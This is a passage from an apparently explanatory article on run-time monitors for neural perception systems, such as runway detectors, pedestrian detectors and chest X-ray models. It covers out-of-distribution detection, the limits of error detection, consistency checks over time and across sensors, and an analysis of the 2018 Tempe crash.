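- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread. Low contrast gives low entropy.
- Edges is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change from the neighbouring pixels. Blur reduces it.

Entropy has the formula

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. With 256 possible values, the maximum is 8, so the monitor divides H by 8. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, or 0.125 after scaling. An image in which every grey value is equally common scores 1.

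The researchers compute each property for all training images and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the results. They choose a quantile beyond which the training set contains too few examples for them to trust the network. Dario and colleagues use the same four properties for the runway detector and give 1% as an example quantile. Their monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they can reject up to 4%.

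Separate limits miss unusual combinations. Suppose that bright training images usually have many edges, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two properties. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness and 1.5 below average in edges is unremarkable on each measure but very unusual on both together. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance for such cases:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

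Here x holds the image's properties, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ their covariances, which describe how they vary together. The unusual image has a distance of 4.7, compared with 1.6 for an image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both properties.

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01, while in the comparison flights it never fell below 0.1. Any limit between those two values would have separated the blurred images from the others. Without the edge measure, the monitor would probably have missed a fault that was obvious to a person. People choose which properties to measure, so they still have to anticipate the kinds of fault that matter.

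Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such methods are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting or weather, but not novel classes or *semantic shifts*. In a semantic shift, the objects belong to known classes but have unfamiliar attributes or appear in unfamiliar arrangements. Examples are an overturned lorry and, for a network trained on summer pictures, people in winter coats. The four properties contain almost no information about what an image shows, and turning a runway photograph upside down changes none of them.

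### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder can capture more of an image's content. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. Developers train it on the same kind of images as the main network, so it learns to preserve the patterns common in them. During operation, the monitor measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, for example with the mean squared error

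e(x) = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where xⱼ is the value of pixel j, x̂ⱼ its rebuilt value and n the number of pixels. The monitor rejects the image if e(x) exceeds a threshold set during training. Another version looks for outliers in the compressed list instead.

Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have used autoencoders in a driving simulator to detect unexpected conditions, such as changes in the weather, before the car misbehaved. They consider these methods more likely than image statistics to detect semantic shifts. But two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the autoencoder may rebuild an image badly when the runway network handles it well, or rebuild it well when the runway network fails.

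Averaging the reconstruction error over all pixels can also hide errors in small objects. A distant runway may cover only 25 by 25 pixels, or 0.06% of a million-pixel image, so even a very poor reconstruction of it hardly changes the average. A large patch of unusual vegetation beside the runway could change the average much more.

A related approach estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution and rejects improbable ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect estimate would not reliably identify unusual inputs. In one of their examples, ordinary inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and unusual inputs come from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values −2 and +2 are equally improbable among ordinary inputs, so the monitor treats them alike. But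 +2 is about 7.4 times as probable among unusual inputs as among ordinary ones, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. The monitor cannot distinguish the two values without knowing something about the unusual inputs.

Developers can supply examples of unusual inputs for training, but these may not resemble the unusual inputs the system later receives. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, since they resemble cups. It did much worse on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for choosing and tuning monitors, also warns that good results on one kind of unusual input don't imply good results on another.

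### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Even better detectors of unusual inputs would miss some errors, because the training distribution and the model scope differ. Guérin and colleagues describe detecting unusual inputs as a proxy for the real goal of detecting the model's errors. This proxy is based on the assumption that a network classifies its training data correctly. But one of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that accepts everything resembling the training data must accept those errors too.

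To find out how much this matters, they tested a detector that makes no mistakes about which inputs are unusual. Nobody can build one, but it is easy to simulate on test data, where the researchers know the source of every image. They started with three collections of small images, two showing everyday objects and animals and one showing house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unusual images, which made 27 data sets:

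- Three sets showed classes that the network had not learned.
- Three contained the original test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation.
- Three contained adversarial images, with small changes calculated to make the network fail.

The researchers repeated the tests with two network architectures, for a total of 54 experiments. The simulated detector rejected every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one. They then measured the detector's recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected, and its precision, the share of its rejections that were errors.

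For novel classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these experiments the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for the altered and adversarial images. Precision was always 1 for novel classes, because a network can't give the right answer if the correct class is not one of its options. Precision was much lower for the other images, since the network still classified many of them correctly.

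A short calculation shows where these results come from. Suppose a test has equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images, and the network is wrong on a share *e* of the ordinary ones and *s* of the unusual ones. The perfect detector catches all the errors on unusual images and none of the others, so its recall is s/(s + e) and its precision is s. The network that classified the brightened photographs had an error rate of 6.3% on the originals, which gives:

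| Unusual images | Network's error rate on them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel classes | 100% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Brightened by a factor of 3 | 44.8% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Brightened by a factor of 2 | 19.6% | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The proxy does worse on both measures as the change becomes milder. The share of unusual images matters even more. If 1% of the images in operation show novel classes and the network keeps its 6.3% error rate on the rest, the perfect detector catches only about 14% of all errors. A test in which half the images are unusual therefore greatly overstates how well the proxy would work in a system that mostly receives familiar inputs.

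Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, which used the network's confidence or internal values. The monitors that were best at detecting unusual inputs were not always the best at detecting errors. One monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting unusual inputs. Developers who choose a monitor by its score on unusual inputs may therefore pass over one that catches more errors.

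Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score for unusual inputs adds anything to the model's own confidence score. Their system accepted a prediction only if both scores passed their thresholds. They measured the share of accepted predictions that were wrong, averaged over all acceptance rates, and counted every accepted unusual image as an error. For a network trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object, when the unusual images were very different, such as handwritten digits, the most helpful extra score reduced this average error rate from 0.368 to 0.313. When the unusual images were similar photographs of other objects, the best extra score reduced it only from 0.202 to 0.196.

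Even these gains are optimistic, because the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose the thresholds on one kind of unusual image and tested them on another. The combined system scored 26.0 out of 100 on a measure that balances precision and recall, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone. Adding a check for unusual inputs can therefore improve on a confidence score alone, but mainly when the inputs differ greatly from the training data.

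### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs as a precaution

Even someone who accepts all this may still want to reject unfamiliar inputs. Testing a network on clear daylight images supports an estimate of its error rate in clear daylight, but not in a sandstorm. The network may be right in a sandstorm, but nobody has evidence of that at the time, so a safety engineer cannot count on it. On this view, it is reasonable to reject some correct predictions outside the tested conditions. Dario and colleagues call this a precautionary principle and accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because they expect such images to be rare.

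The strength of this argument depends on how often unfamiliar conditions occur and what the system does after an alarm. Pilots have time to take over three miles from the runway, but at the near end of the cone, an aircraft flying at 140 knots is about two seconds from the aiming point, and a sudden handover could be more dangerous than continuing. Rejections can also be far more common than errors. When Dario and colleagues added medium fog to their test images, the runway detector's error rate rose only from 20% to 26%, but the monitor based on image statistics rejected 79% of the images.

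Once engineers have measured how well the network performs in fog, they have less reason to reject every foggy image. They can decide whether the error rate is acceptable, or collect foggy training images and extend the domain. Li, Lu and colleagues similarly argue that a model should often cope with mild changes, such as noisy images or pictures from a different hospital's scanner, rather than flag them. Coping with mild changes and detecting novel objects can conflict. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of unusual images, it became better at detecting most kinds of novel object, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

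## Why such rules cannot tell a wrong prediction from a right one

Checks on the hardware, the operating domain and the input don't examine whether the network's answer is correct. The obvious remedy is a rule about the answer itself. For a car's pedestrian detector, it could be

G ( network reports a pedestrian ↔ a pedestrian is in view ).

This is a proper formula of temporal logic, and a monitor can read its left side from the network's output, but the right side is a problem. The factory robot's braking rule meets four conditions: a property that engineers can write down, variables they can measure, independence from the monitored part, and simplicity. A rule about a pedestrian label has difficulty meeting each of them.

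### The four conditions applied to a wrong label

A colour image of a million pixels is a list of three million numbers. A pedestrian is a person on foot, but that definition doesn't mention pixel values. Someone in a dark coat at dusk and the same person in a white shirt at noon produce very different numbers, while a life-sized poster can produce almost the same numbers as a real person. The survey *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) concludes that it is very hard to derive a correctness specification for vision from first principles. A formula that was true of exactly the images with pedestrians would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the car wouldn't need the network.

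The second condition is that the monitor can measure what it checks. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that many systems can measure the state that a run-time monitor checks, but perception systems can't. An object detector can overlook an object, report one that isn't there, or give an object the wrong class or size. A monitor can't observe any of these errors directly, so it has to look for indirect signs.

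Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the problem with an emergency braking system. The car must stop if the object ahead is a pedestrian but only slow down slightly if it is a moving vehicle. A laser measures the distance to either but cannot distinguish them. Engineers could make the car stop for every object, as the factory robot does, but on a road this would be far too cautious. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 15.5 metres to stop. At that speed, a car driving one second behind another is only about 14 metres away, so the rule would trigger an emergency stop in ordinary traffic.

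Engineers can improve the rule by using the speed at which the gap closes, which a laser can estimate from successive distances. The car could then follow another at a steady speed. But the rule would respond the same way to a pedestrian and a slow scooter if both were at the same distance and approaching at the same speed. Camera pixels contain the information needed to tell them apart, but no one can write a braking rule from raw pixel values. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to monitor the learned component that finds the pedestrians.

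A more detailed laser scan also contains information about an object's shape, but the program that interprets this information is usually another learned model. This affects the third condition, independence. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, note that engineers usually cannot confirm or refute an image classification with sensors and software that don't use machine learning. A second network can run on its own hardware with its own sensor, but it also makes mistakes, and the two networks may share weaknesses. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor cannot determine which, as with two processors in lockstep.

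Engineers could try to describe the images on which their network fails, instead of defining a pedestrian. Some failures follow a simple pattern, such as darkness, but others are scattered among similar images that the network classifies correctly. A rule that separated them would be too complicated to verify by hand, and it would become outdated when the network was retrained. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test images before retraining and on 50 after, and 30 of those images are the same. A monitor that recognized the old errors perfectly would miss 20 of the new errors and raise 20 false alarms. The braking rule would need no change, because stopping distance doesn't depend on the network's parameters. A learned error detector also becomes outdated after retraining, but engineers can refit it to new test results without describing the errors in words.

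### What engineers report

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people about these difficulties. Eight came from five companies, in fields such as car manufacturing, automated driving and telecommunications, and two were academics who had worked in industry. The researchers identified 17 challenges in six groups.

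One challenge was the lack of failure models. In conventional software, engineers can trace how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails, so they know what to monitor. Four interviewees said they could see only what went into the learned model and what came out. When a car behaved wrongly, one of them couldn't tell whether classification, planning or execution had caused it.

Five interviewees had trouble deciding which quantity to check and what limits to set. Many monitors use the model's confidence, but the interviewees didn't know how it related to correct behaviour. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" Safety standards gave them little help. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, specifies acceptable failure rates for hardware, but for software it regulates the development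 process instead.

A car's computer has little capacity to spare for a monitor, and a monitor that checks the model's detections also rejects some correct ones. One interviewee objected that companies were shifting all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both.

One interviewee's network was a black box because the supplier kept its details secret, and Heyn and colleagues recommend less restrictive protection of intellectual property. Access to the network's internal values would give engineers more to monitor, but it wouldn't tell them the correct label for an image. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimum image brightness as an example of a rule that engineers can specify, but such a rule checks the image, not the network's answer.

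Ten interviews can't show how common each problem is, and the companies' contact persons helped choose the interviewees. But larger studies report related difficulties. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, mostly outside safety-critical fields. These practitioners also struggled to set alarm thresholds, and frequent alarms wore them out. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists two difficulties among the most frequently reported challenges: finding which component caused a problem, and gaps in skills and organization.

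### Flipping the rejected answers

Detecting errors is hard even for a learned detector, which doesn't need a written definition of a pedestrian. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested three learned monitors on 79 data sets with unusual images, and the monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random.

A short calculation shows how much a good error detector would have to achieve. Take a classifier with two possible answers, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", that is wrong on a share *e* of all images. Let *g* be the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm, which is the monitor's *safety gain*. Let *c* be the share on which the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm anyway, which is its *availability cost*. Now build a second classifier that keeps the model's answer when there is no alarm and gives the opposite answer when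 there is one. It corrects the errors in *g* and spoils the correct answers in *c*, so its accuracy is

1 − e + g − c.

A perfect monitor has g = e and c = 0, which gives an accuracy of 1. An imperfect monitor improves the classifier exactly when g is greater than c, meaning that more than half of its alarms are correct.

Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and two monitors each catch 40 of these errors. The first monitor also raises 60 false alarms, so flipping the answers it rejects would increase the number of errors from 50 to 70. The second raises only 10 false alarms, so flipping the answers it rejects would reduce the errors to 20. Combining the model with the second monitor would therefore produce a much better pedestrian classifier than the model alone.

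If a two-class model makes the best possible use of the information in each image, no monitor can use the same image to pick out a group on which the model is usually wrong, because flipping the answers in that group would improve the model. At least half of the monitor's alarms would therefore be false on average. Real models are not this good, which leaves room for a monitor to do better, but the task gets harder as models improve. If a monitor catches 80% of the errors of a model that is wrong 5% of the time, most of its alarms are correct as long as it flags fewer than about 4.2% of the correct predictions. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.8%.

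In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried flipping predictions from ten leading models that examine chest X-rays for five conditions. For each condition, they trained an error detector on the model's output and on patient data such as age and sex. They measured the chance that the detector gives a wrong prediction a higher score than a right one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.88 across the five conditions and 0.96 for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

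The researchers then flipped the most suspicious answers. They judged that a model would benefit only if more than half of the flagged answers were wrong and, among patients who had the condition, flipping corrected at least as many answers as it made wrong. The models' F1 score, which balances precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, improved by only 0.008 for consolidation and 0.002 on average. A detector can therefore rank errors well and still find few groups of predictions that are mostly wrong.

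### More than two classes

With many classes, an alarm rules out only one label, and a program correcting the answer has to choose among the rest. Let *q* be the chance that its new choice is right after a correct alarm. The accuracy becomes 1 − e + qg − c, so replacing the rejected answers helps only if more than 1/(1 + q) of the alarms are correct.

| Number of classes | How the program chooses a new label | Share of alarms that must be correct |
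|---|---|---|
| 2 | The only other label | More than 50% |
| 10 | The model's second choice, if right 60% of the time | More than 62.5% |
| 10 | At random | More than 90% |
| 1,000 | At random | More than 99.9% |

When there are more than two possible answers, a monitor can correctly flag errors without making a better classifier possible. Suppose an image leaves a 40% chance that the object is a bicycle, 35% that it is a pedestrian and 25% that it is a scooter. "Bicycle" is the best answer, but it is wrong 60% of the time, so an alarm would usually be correct. Changing the answer to "pedestrian" would raise the chance of error to 65%. The runway detector has even more alternatives, since an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 250 billion possible boxes. An alarm that rejects one of them gives the pilots very little information about where the runway is.

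The original argument applies again if the monitor can judge any label for an image, not only the one the model chose. A program could then try each label until the monitor accepted one, so a perfect monitor of this kind would give a perfect classifier for any number of classes.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a related result about images that an attacker has changed slightly. Suppose a classifier that can reject images gives the right answer for an original image. For every altered version within a distance ε, it either gives the right answer or rejects the image. One can turn it into a classifier that gives the right answer for every version within ε/2:

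1. If the first classifier accepts the altered image, keep its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the classifier accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is among them.
3. Use the answer for the accepted image. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the answer is right.

The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search in step 2 would take far too long to run, but Tramèr used the result to test whether published claims were plausible. A detector that withstands changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range on 90% of images implies a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4/255 on 90%. The best classifier known at the time did so on about 79%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers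 far better than any then known, and later tests completely defeated many of those detectors.

The proof doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, because it needs an original image that the classifier gets right. If the runway detector puts its box around a taxiway in an unaltered photograph, there may be no correctly classified image nearby.

### Extra information and the option to abstain

Error detection is still possible, because a monitor can have information that the model lacks. Chen and colleagues point out that a hospital knows its patients' ages and medical histories, while the developers of an X-ray model may never see such data. But the patient data alone hardly helped. Detectors that used only these data scored 0.60, compared with 0.75 for a simple measure of how close the model's output was to its decision threshold. A monitor could also use another sensor, a larger model or more time,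 but the interviews showed that a car may have little computing capacity for this, and the runway detector has about 75 seconds for the whole approach.

Engineers should often give the extra information to the model itself. But a hospital may be unable to retrain a model it bought, and a separate monitor can keep working when the main sensor fails.

A monitor can also be useful when most of its alarms are false. In the example with 1,000 images, the first monitor rejected 100 predictions, 60 of them correct, but it reduced the number of undetected errors from 50 to 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how disruptive each rejection is. A radiologist can take a second look at 100 X-rays, but a landing aircraft could hardly hand over control on every tenth image.

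Recognizing that a question is hard can be much easier than answering it. A person can see that a licence plate is too blurred to read, even if they don't know its number. The flipping argument rules out perfect monitors that are easy to build, but imperfect ones may still be useful.

### Rules about consequences

Engineers can sometimes write a rule that prevents harm without checking whether the predicted label is correct. If a factory robot stops for any obstacle, it doesn't matter whether its network has mistaken a person for a box. This works when one response is safe and practical for every possible label.

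A rule can identify situations in which a mistake would be dangerous, even if it cannot tell whether a prediction is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe research on a self-driving car whose obstacle detector could cause a collision only at certain speeds and distances, so a monitor could ignore errors outside those conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors by how well they prevent hazardous errors and ignore harmless ones. Two simple learned monitors did no better than random alarms. A monitor based on fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "close" can be partly true, prevented hazardous errors about as well as the others, with far fewer false alarms.

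A rule about consequences works only if sensors can measure the consequence in time. In the car, they can measure the distance to whatever lies ahead. A missed finding on an X-ray may harm the patient months later, so a monitor has nothing comparable to measure when the model gives its answer.

### Answers that a program can check exactly

When a task's answers are hard to find but easy to check, the four conditions can hold even if a learned model produces the answers. Suppose a network sorts a list of numbers. A monitor can check that no number is greater than the next and that the output contains the same numbers as the input. If both checks pass, the answer is right. This rule needs no sensor and doesn't depend on the network, so it stays valid after retraining.

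Mathematical proofs are a more impressive case. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) announced new results by an internal model, some with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, about 45% of the 722 papers had Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error.

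People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about. In around 38 of 290 cases, the Lean code neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Xena also shows how easily a statement can go wrong, using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. If an author writes "natural numbers" in Lean, the statement includes zero and becomes false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

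Computer code allows similar checks. Tests show whether a program gives the right output for the tested inputs, and a formal proof can cover all inputs within its stated assumptions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Tolmach and Klaus stress in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that such a proof covers only the specification and the program model it uses. For example, engineers could prove that the runway detector's code never crashes with a memory error, but the network could still put its box around a taxiway.

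## Checking predictions for consistency over time, in space and across sensors

A program can't check a single runway box as completely as it can check a sorted list, but it can check whether several boxes could all be right. If the detector finds the runway in one image, loses it in the next and finds it again a tenth of a second later, at least one of those answers is probably wrong, because a runway doesn't disappear and reappear that quickly. Engineers can write this rule without describing a runway in pixels, so of the rules that apply to predictions, it is the most similar to the robot's braking rule.

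### Model assertions

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) called such rules model assertions, after the assertions that programmers put into code to catch impossible values. A model assertion is a function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a score. Zero means the function found nothing wrong, and a higher score means a more serious inconsistency. The researchers tested six assertions, each written in at most 60 lines of code. One of them uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

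| Assertion | Data | Raises an alarm when | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | Street video | A vehicle disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | Street video | A vehicle appears and soon disappears | 88% |
| Multibox | Street video, driving | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Driving | Camera and lidar boxes don't match | 98% |
| News | Television news | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
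| ECG | Heart recordings | The diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |

The researchers estimated precision by checking 50 alarms per assertion. Even if all 50 were correct, the assertion's true precision could still be about 94%. The false "flicker" and "appear" alarms came from mistakes in deciding which boxes belonged to the same vehicle.

Kang and colleagues did not measure recall, so their results show that an alarm usually means an error, but not that a prediction without an alarm is correct. The assertions caught some errors that a check on confidence would miss, such as wrong boxes in the street video that had higher confidence scores than about 94% of all boxes.

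The alarms can also help improve the model. The researchers used neighbouring images to fill in missing boxes, then retrained the street-video detector on 1,000 images, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, with no new human labels.

### One rule over five images

By default, Kang and colleagues allow an object to appear or disappear at most once within T seconds. Let pₖ be 1 if the detector reports the object in image k, and 0 otherwise. The number of changes in the last T seconds is

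c = Σ |pₖ − pₖ₋₁|,

and the rule in temporal logic is

G ( c ≤ 1 ).

Suppose the runway detector processes ten images a second and T is 0.5 seconds. The table shows four possible sequences.

| What happens | Detections in images 1 to 5 | Changes | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the runway once | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | Image 4 |
| The detector reports a runway that isn't there | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | Image 4 |
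| The runway comes into view | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | None |
| The detector puts every box around a taxiway | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | None |

In the first two rows, the alarm comes one image after the error, because at image 3 the monitor cannot distinguish an error from the runway really leaving or entering the view. The alarm also doesn't identify which image is wrong, because a missed runway and a false one produce the same number of changes.

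The last row shows a more serious limit. The aircraft moves only about 7 metres between images, or 0.13% of its distance to the aiming point at 3 nautical miles, so consecutive images are almost identical. A network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway in one image will probably do so again in the next. Five errors in a row are therefore likely to be more common than the roughly one in 3 million sequences expected if errors occurred independently in 5% of images. Ferreira and colleagues similarly conclude that model assertions cannot guarantee that a network's decision is safe.

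### Limits on size and position

Engineers can catch some persistent errors by checking whether a box has a plausible size and position. The camera formula that gives the runway's position in the image also gives its width. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, the box around a runway 45 metres wide should be about 24 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles and 73 at 1 nautical mile. The box around a taxiway 23 metres wide would be only about 12 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles, so a minimum width could reject it.

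The monitor can also use the aircraft's position from satellite navigation to calculate where the runway should appear in the image, then compare the box with that place. If the taxiway is 180 metres to the side of the runway, a box around the taxiway will be about 97 pixels from the expected place.

The comparison is too coarse to confirm that a box is accurate. An error of 0.1 degrees in the measured heading moves the expected position by about 5 pixels, more than a fifth of the distant runway's width. A box misplaced by that much would fall below the required IoU of 0.7. The check also stops working if the aircraft loses its satellite signal, when the pilots may need the camera most.

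Limits can come from data instead of geometry. Ferreira and colleagues describe one method that learns the usual box sizes in different parts of an image, and another that learns when objects on a production line should pass each point. These methods need less knowledge of the scene, but they may reject a correct box around an unusually large or small object.

### Temporal logic for objects in video

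Signal temporal logic works well for a fixed set of measurements, such as speed and distance. In a video, the number of objects changes from image to image, and a rule may have to follow one object through several of them. *PerceMon* (2021) presents a tool that checks such rules during operation. Its language, Spatio-temporal Quality Logic, can refer to an object's identity and class and to the area its box covers. In simplified notation, a rule for pedestrians might be

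G ∀x ( x is a pedestrian away from the image's edge → x is also in the next image ),

where ∀x means "for every detected object x". Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a related language for analysing recorded data. Some of its rules can reveal errors without ground truth, and the researchers identified a part of the language that a program can check efficiently.

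However, the pedestrian rule doesn't catch a pedestrian whom the network misses in every image. That person is never among the detected objects, so the rule is still satisfied.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses rules about embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a learned model converts its observations, instead of rules about lists of objects. Engineers then have to show that a rule about these numbers matches the intended rule about the real scene. They can test this on examples with known ground truth, but the model may still represent a new scene badly.

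### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can reveal an error that the first repeats in every image. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box in the vehicle's path. The camera's network classified it as a truck, while the lidar's network identified no vehicle. When the ID.3 got close enough to the box, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

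The monitor compares objects only inside a zone that depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. The sensors have different ranges and fields of view, so comparing everything they detect would cause many unnecessary alarms. The test showed that the mechanism works but did not measure how often it misses errors or raises false alarms. The box was also a real obstacle, so stopping was reasonable whichever network was right.

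Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, give better evidence of how much such a comparison can catch. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same recordings and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found.

| Objects | Both found | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
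| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Within 10 metres | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Beyond 50 metres | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

The camera detector missed 53.6% of all objects, the sum of the last two columns. The lidar detector found some of these, equal to 22.4% of all objects, so comparing the two detectors could expose about 42% of the camera's misses. That share is 36% for pedestrians and 72% for objects within 10 metres. The comparison can't expose the camera's other misses because the lidar detector missed those objects too.

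The two detectors missed the same 31% of objects, more than the roughly 21% expected if their misses were independent. Distance explains part of the difference, since faraway objects are hard for both. But even within 10 metres, they shared 5.2% of misses, compared with about 2.9% expected by chance. The exact shares depend on the detectors. The study also covers only missed objects, not boxes around things that aren't there.

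Disagreements are too common for a car to brake at each one, since only one of the two detectors found the object in 31% of cases. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* describes two simple ways to combine the detectors' answers. The first is to accept an object if either detector reports it. This would find 68.8% of the objects in Cao and colleagues' data, but would also let through both detectors' false reports. The second is to accept an object only if both detectors report it, which would remove many false reports but find only 37.8% of the objects.

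A better rule would identify which sensor is wrong. Cao and colleagues found that cones and pedestrians with fewer than five lidar points were visible only to the camera 54 to 67% of the time, which is weak support for always trusting the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier ones and distrusting the sensor whose data differ more from the prediction. This could help when one sensor suddenly fails, but less when it has been wrong from the start.

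Adding sensors only for monitoring is also not always worth the cost in production vehicles, according to *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar detectors.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software computed. The system reported no sensor or system failure. The car was on a mapped route and below its 45 mph limit, and Uber allowed tests at night. Rules about hardware and the operating domain would therefore probably not have raised an alarm.

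| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
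| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so treated her as stationary.

A monitor that allowed at most one change of class per second would have sounded an alarm about 3.8 seconds before impact, because the lidar classification changed at 4.2 seconds and again at about 3.8. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 metres from impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within the software's limits on braking. The actual system detected the emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when the car was about 22 metres away.

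This result depends on how the rule is worded. Engineers might ignore the label "unknown", because an approaching object often changes from unknown to a known class as the sensors get a better view. The only remaining change is then from vehicle to bicycle, and the rule never fires. A stricter version that forbids any change between known classes would have fired at 2.6 seconds, when the car was about 50 metres away and could still have stopped.

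A rule about movement would not depend on the class. If the software predicts that an object will stand still, the object should be in the same place a second later. Someone walking at 5 km/h moves about 1.4 metres in a second. With a tolerance of 1 metre, this rule could have fired at about 4.2 seconds. But the monitor would have needed its own record of the object's positions, because the main software kept discarding them.

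The system would also have needed to respond suitably to an alarm. Uber's software suppressed braking for one second after it recognized an emergency because the company feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down until about a second before the crash. The timeline covers only one object, so it doesn't show how often harmless objects would have triggered the same rule by changing class.

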